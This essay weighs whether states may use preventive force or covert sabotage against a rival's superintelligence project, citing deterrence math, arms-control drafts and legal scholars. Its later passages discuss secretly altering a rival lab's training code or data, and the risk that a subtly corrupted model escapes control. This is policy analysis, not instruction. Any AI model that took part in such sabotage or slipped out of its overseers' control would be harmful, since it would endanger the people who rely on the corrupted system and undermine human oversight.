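The best argument for treating superintelligence as an imminent threat is that a state may have no defence once a rival has it. When a neighbour finishes a bomber factory, a state can still build air defences, find allies or threaten retaliation. But if a rival reaches superintelligence, the state might lose its nuclear deterrent and fall behind in every other field too. Its last chance to defend itself would then come before the superintelligence existed, even if the rival waited years to attack.

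The argument assumes that the rival would gain the capability to dominate. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loser of the race is wholly dominated and has no credible way to strike back. The paper's comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much difference retaliation makes. Suppose a state can disarm its enemy with probability π and gain *V*, but suffers harm *D* if the strike fails. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, it gains by striking only if

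π*V* > (1 − π)*D*.

If *V* is 100 and *D* is 1,000, π must be above 0.91. If *D* is 10,000, it must be above 0.99. The attacker would therefore need to be nearly certain that its superintelligence could find the enemy's submarines. Patell and Guest likewise stress that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold before retaliation stopped being disastrous. They add that any advantage might be temporary, because rivals could catch up.

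The argument also assumes intent. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt about the United States: that AI could make it dominant at all, that it is on course to become dominant, and that it would want to use its dominance to threaten other countries' survival. If each had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. A one-in-eight chance of national destruction is still frightening, but a government that takes it seriously also has to take seriously the risk that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could lead to national destruction.

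Patell and Guest do not think promises would easily remove the fear. A government that expected enormous gains from dominance might break its word and accept the damage to its reputation. Even sincere leaders could change their minds or lose office before they had the power to dominate anyone. This makes the commitment problem worse than with an ordinary rising state. But being unable to make a believable promise does not mean that a state has decided to attack, and Ferzan would say it has done nothing to lose its protection.

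Every preventive war rests on much the same reasoning, that a rival is growing, its promises can't be trusted and resistance will soon be impossible. Vattel asked whether neighbours must wait until they can no longer defend themselves. Superintelligence differs in that they might lose that ability completely and permanently. This strengthens the argument if the rival will in fact become impossible to resist, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

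Either country could also use this argument against the other. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If China could claim a last chance to stop an American recursion, the United States could make the same claim about the Chinese project six months later. A rule that lets two rivals attack each other for doing the same research can hardly be used to identify the aggressor.

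A supporter could reply that a catastrophe need not be close if it is certain. Dipert and, in the Danube case, the International Court of Justice both accepted something similar. The reply is sound when the catastrophe really is certain. If everyone knew that a project would destroy another country in three years, it would be odd to insist on waiting until the last week.

The reply is more convincing when the danger is a system that is likely to escape control than when it is a rival state that may become aggressive. Tests could in principle settle much of the question of whether engineers can control a system, since it is partly technical, but whether a government will use its dominance to attack depends on decisions that its leaders have not yet made. Even if a catastrophe were certain to happen in three years, states would have that time to try other ways of preventing it.

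### Have peaceful means failed?

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Beijing called the talks an AI dialogue. The talks make it hard for either government to claim that sabotage is its only option.

Even Oakley's permissive test leads to this conclusion. He writes in his Lieber Institute article that a state need not try every diplomatic option, but that the alternatives to force must be impracticable, not merely incomplete. His model case is talks in which one side repeatedly makes and breaks commitments. The superintelligence dialogue is too new to have such a record. If one government used it to gain time for a secret recursion, the other would have a better case that talks had failed.

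The two governments also have plenty to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft treaty, would ban the largest training runs. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²² computing operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips could complete in about a week. States would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared sites. According to the draft's notes, concentrating chips would make them easier to disable if a state kept breaking the agreement.

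Those 120 days would be enough if a recursion took a year, but not if it took a few weeks, so states have good reason to start negotiating before anyone attempts one. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate the risk of war as low if states jointly build the means to carry out a halt, and high if they rely on threats of sabotage. These ratings are only their judgement, but they suggest that sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement.

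A state also has options that need no agreement. It could protect its nuclear forces or, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, steal the rival's model to keep up. A commenter who defends MAIM replies that theft is a kind of sabotage too, because it narrows the rival's lead. But espionage is much easier to defend in law than destroying a data centre, and if theft would remove the danger of domination, destruction isn't necessary. Theft would not reduce the danger that an AI might escape, and could increase it by giving a second government a copy.

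### Does it matter if the sabotage is secret and bloodless?

Suppose a state decides to stop a laboratory whose AI is rapidly improving itself. It could bomb the data centre and kill thirty technicians, or secretly alter the training code so that months of work produce a useless model. Both acts would be preventive, because the state would be acting for the same reason and against the same distant threat.

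The method changes which legal rules apply. Bombing the project is a use of force, so it needs a justification such as self-defence, and the government has to argue about imminence. Altering the project's code may not count as force if it breaks no machines. Corn and Jensen write that debates about imminence can then "quickly fall away". The state would still have to respect the ban on coercive intervention and, in most governments' view, the other state's sovereignty.

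Sabotaging a model kills nobody, so Walzer's main objection to preventive war does not apply, and a government could reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need for an air raid. The wrong done to the laboratory is closer to theft or vandalism. If the suspicion turned out to be false, the state could compensate the laboratory, though it is unlikely to offer if it wants to keep its role secret.

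Sabotage that injures no one can still lead to violence. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as warning that a damaging enough cyber attack might bring a nuclear response. A state that discovers corrupted code may not know whether the intruder meant to delay one project or to disable its armed forces.

The corrupted model may also do harm. Corn and Jensen quote an American commission's warning that small changes to training data can alter how an AI system behaves. Engineers will probably discard a model that sabotage has completely spoiled, but if the damage is too subtle to notice, they may use the model in hospitals or power stations, or to design its successor. A saboteur who feared that the rival would lose control of its AI could then have made a loss of control more likely.
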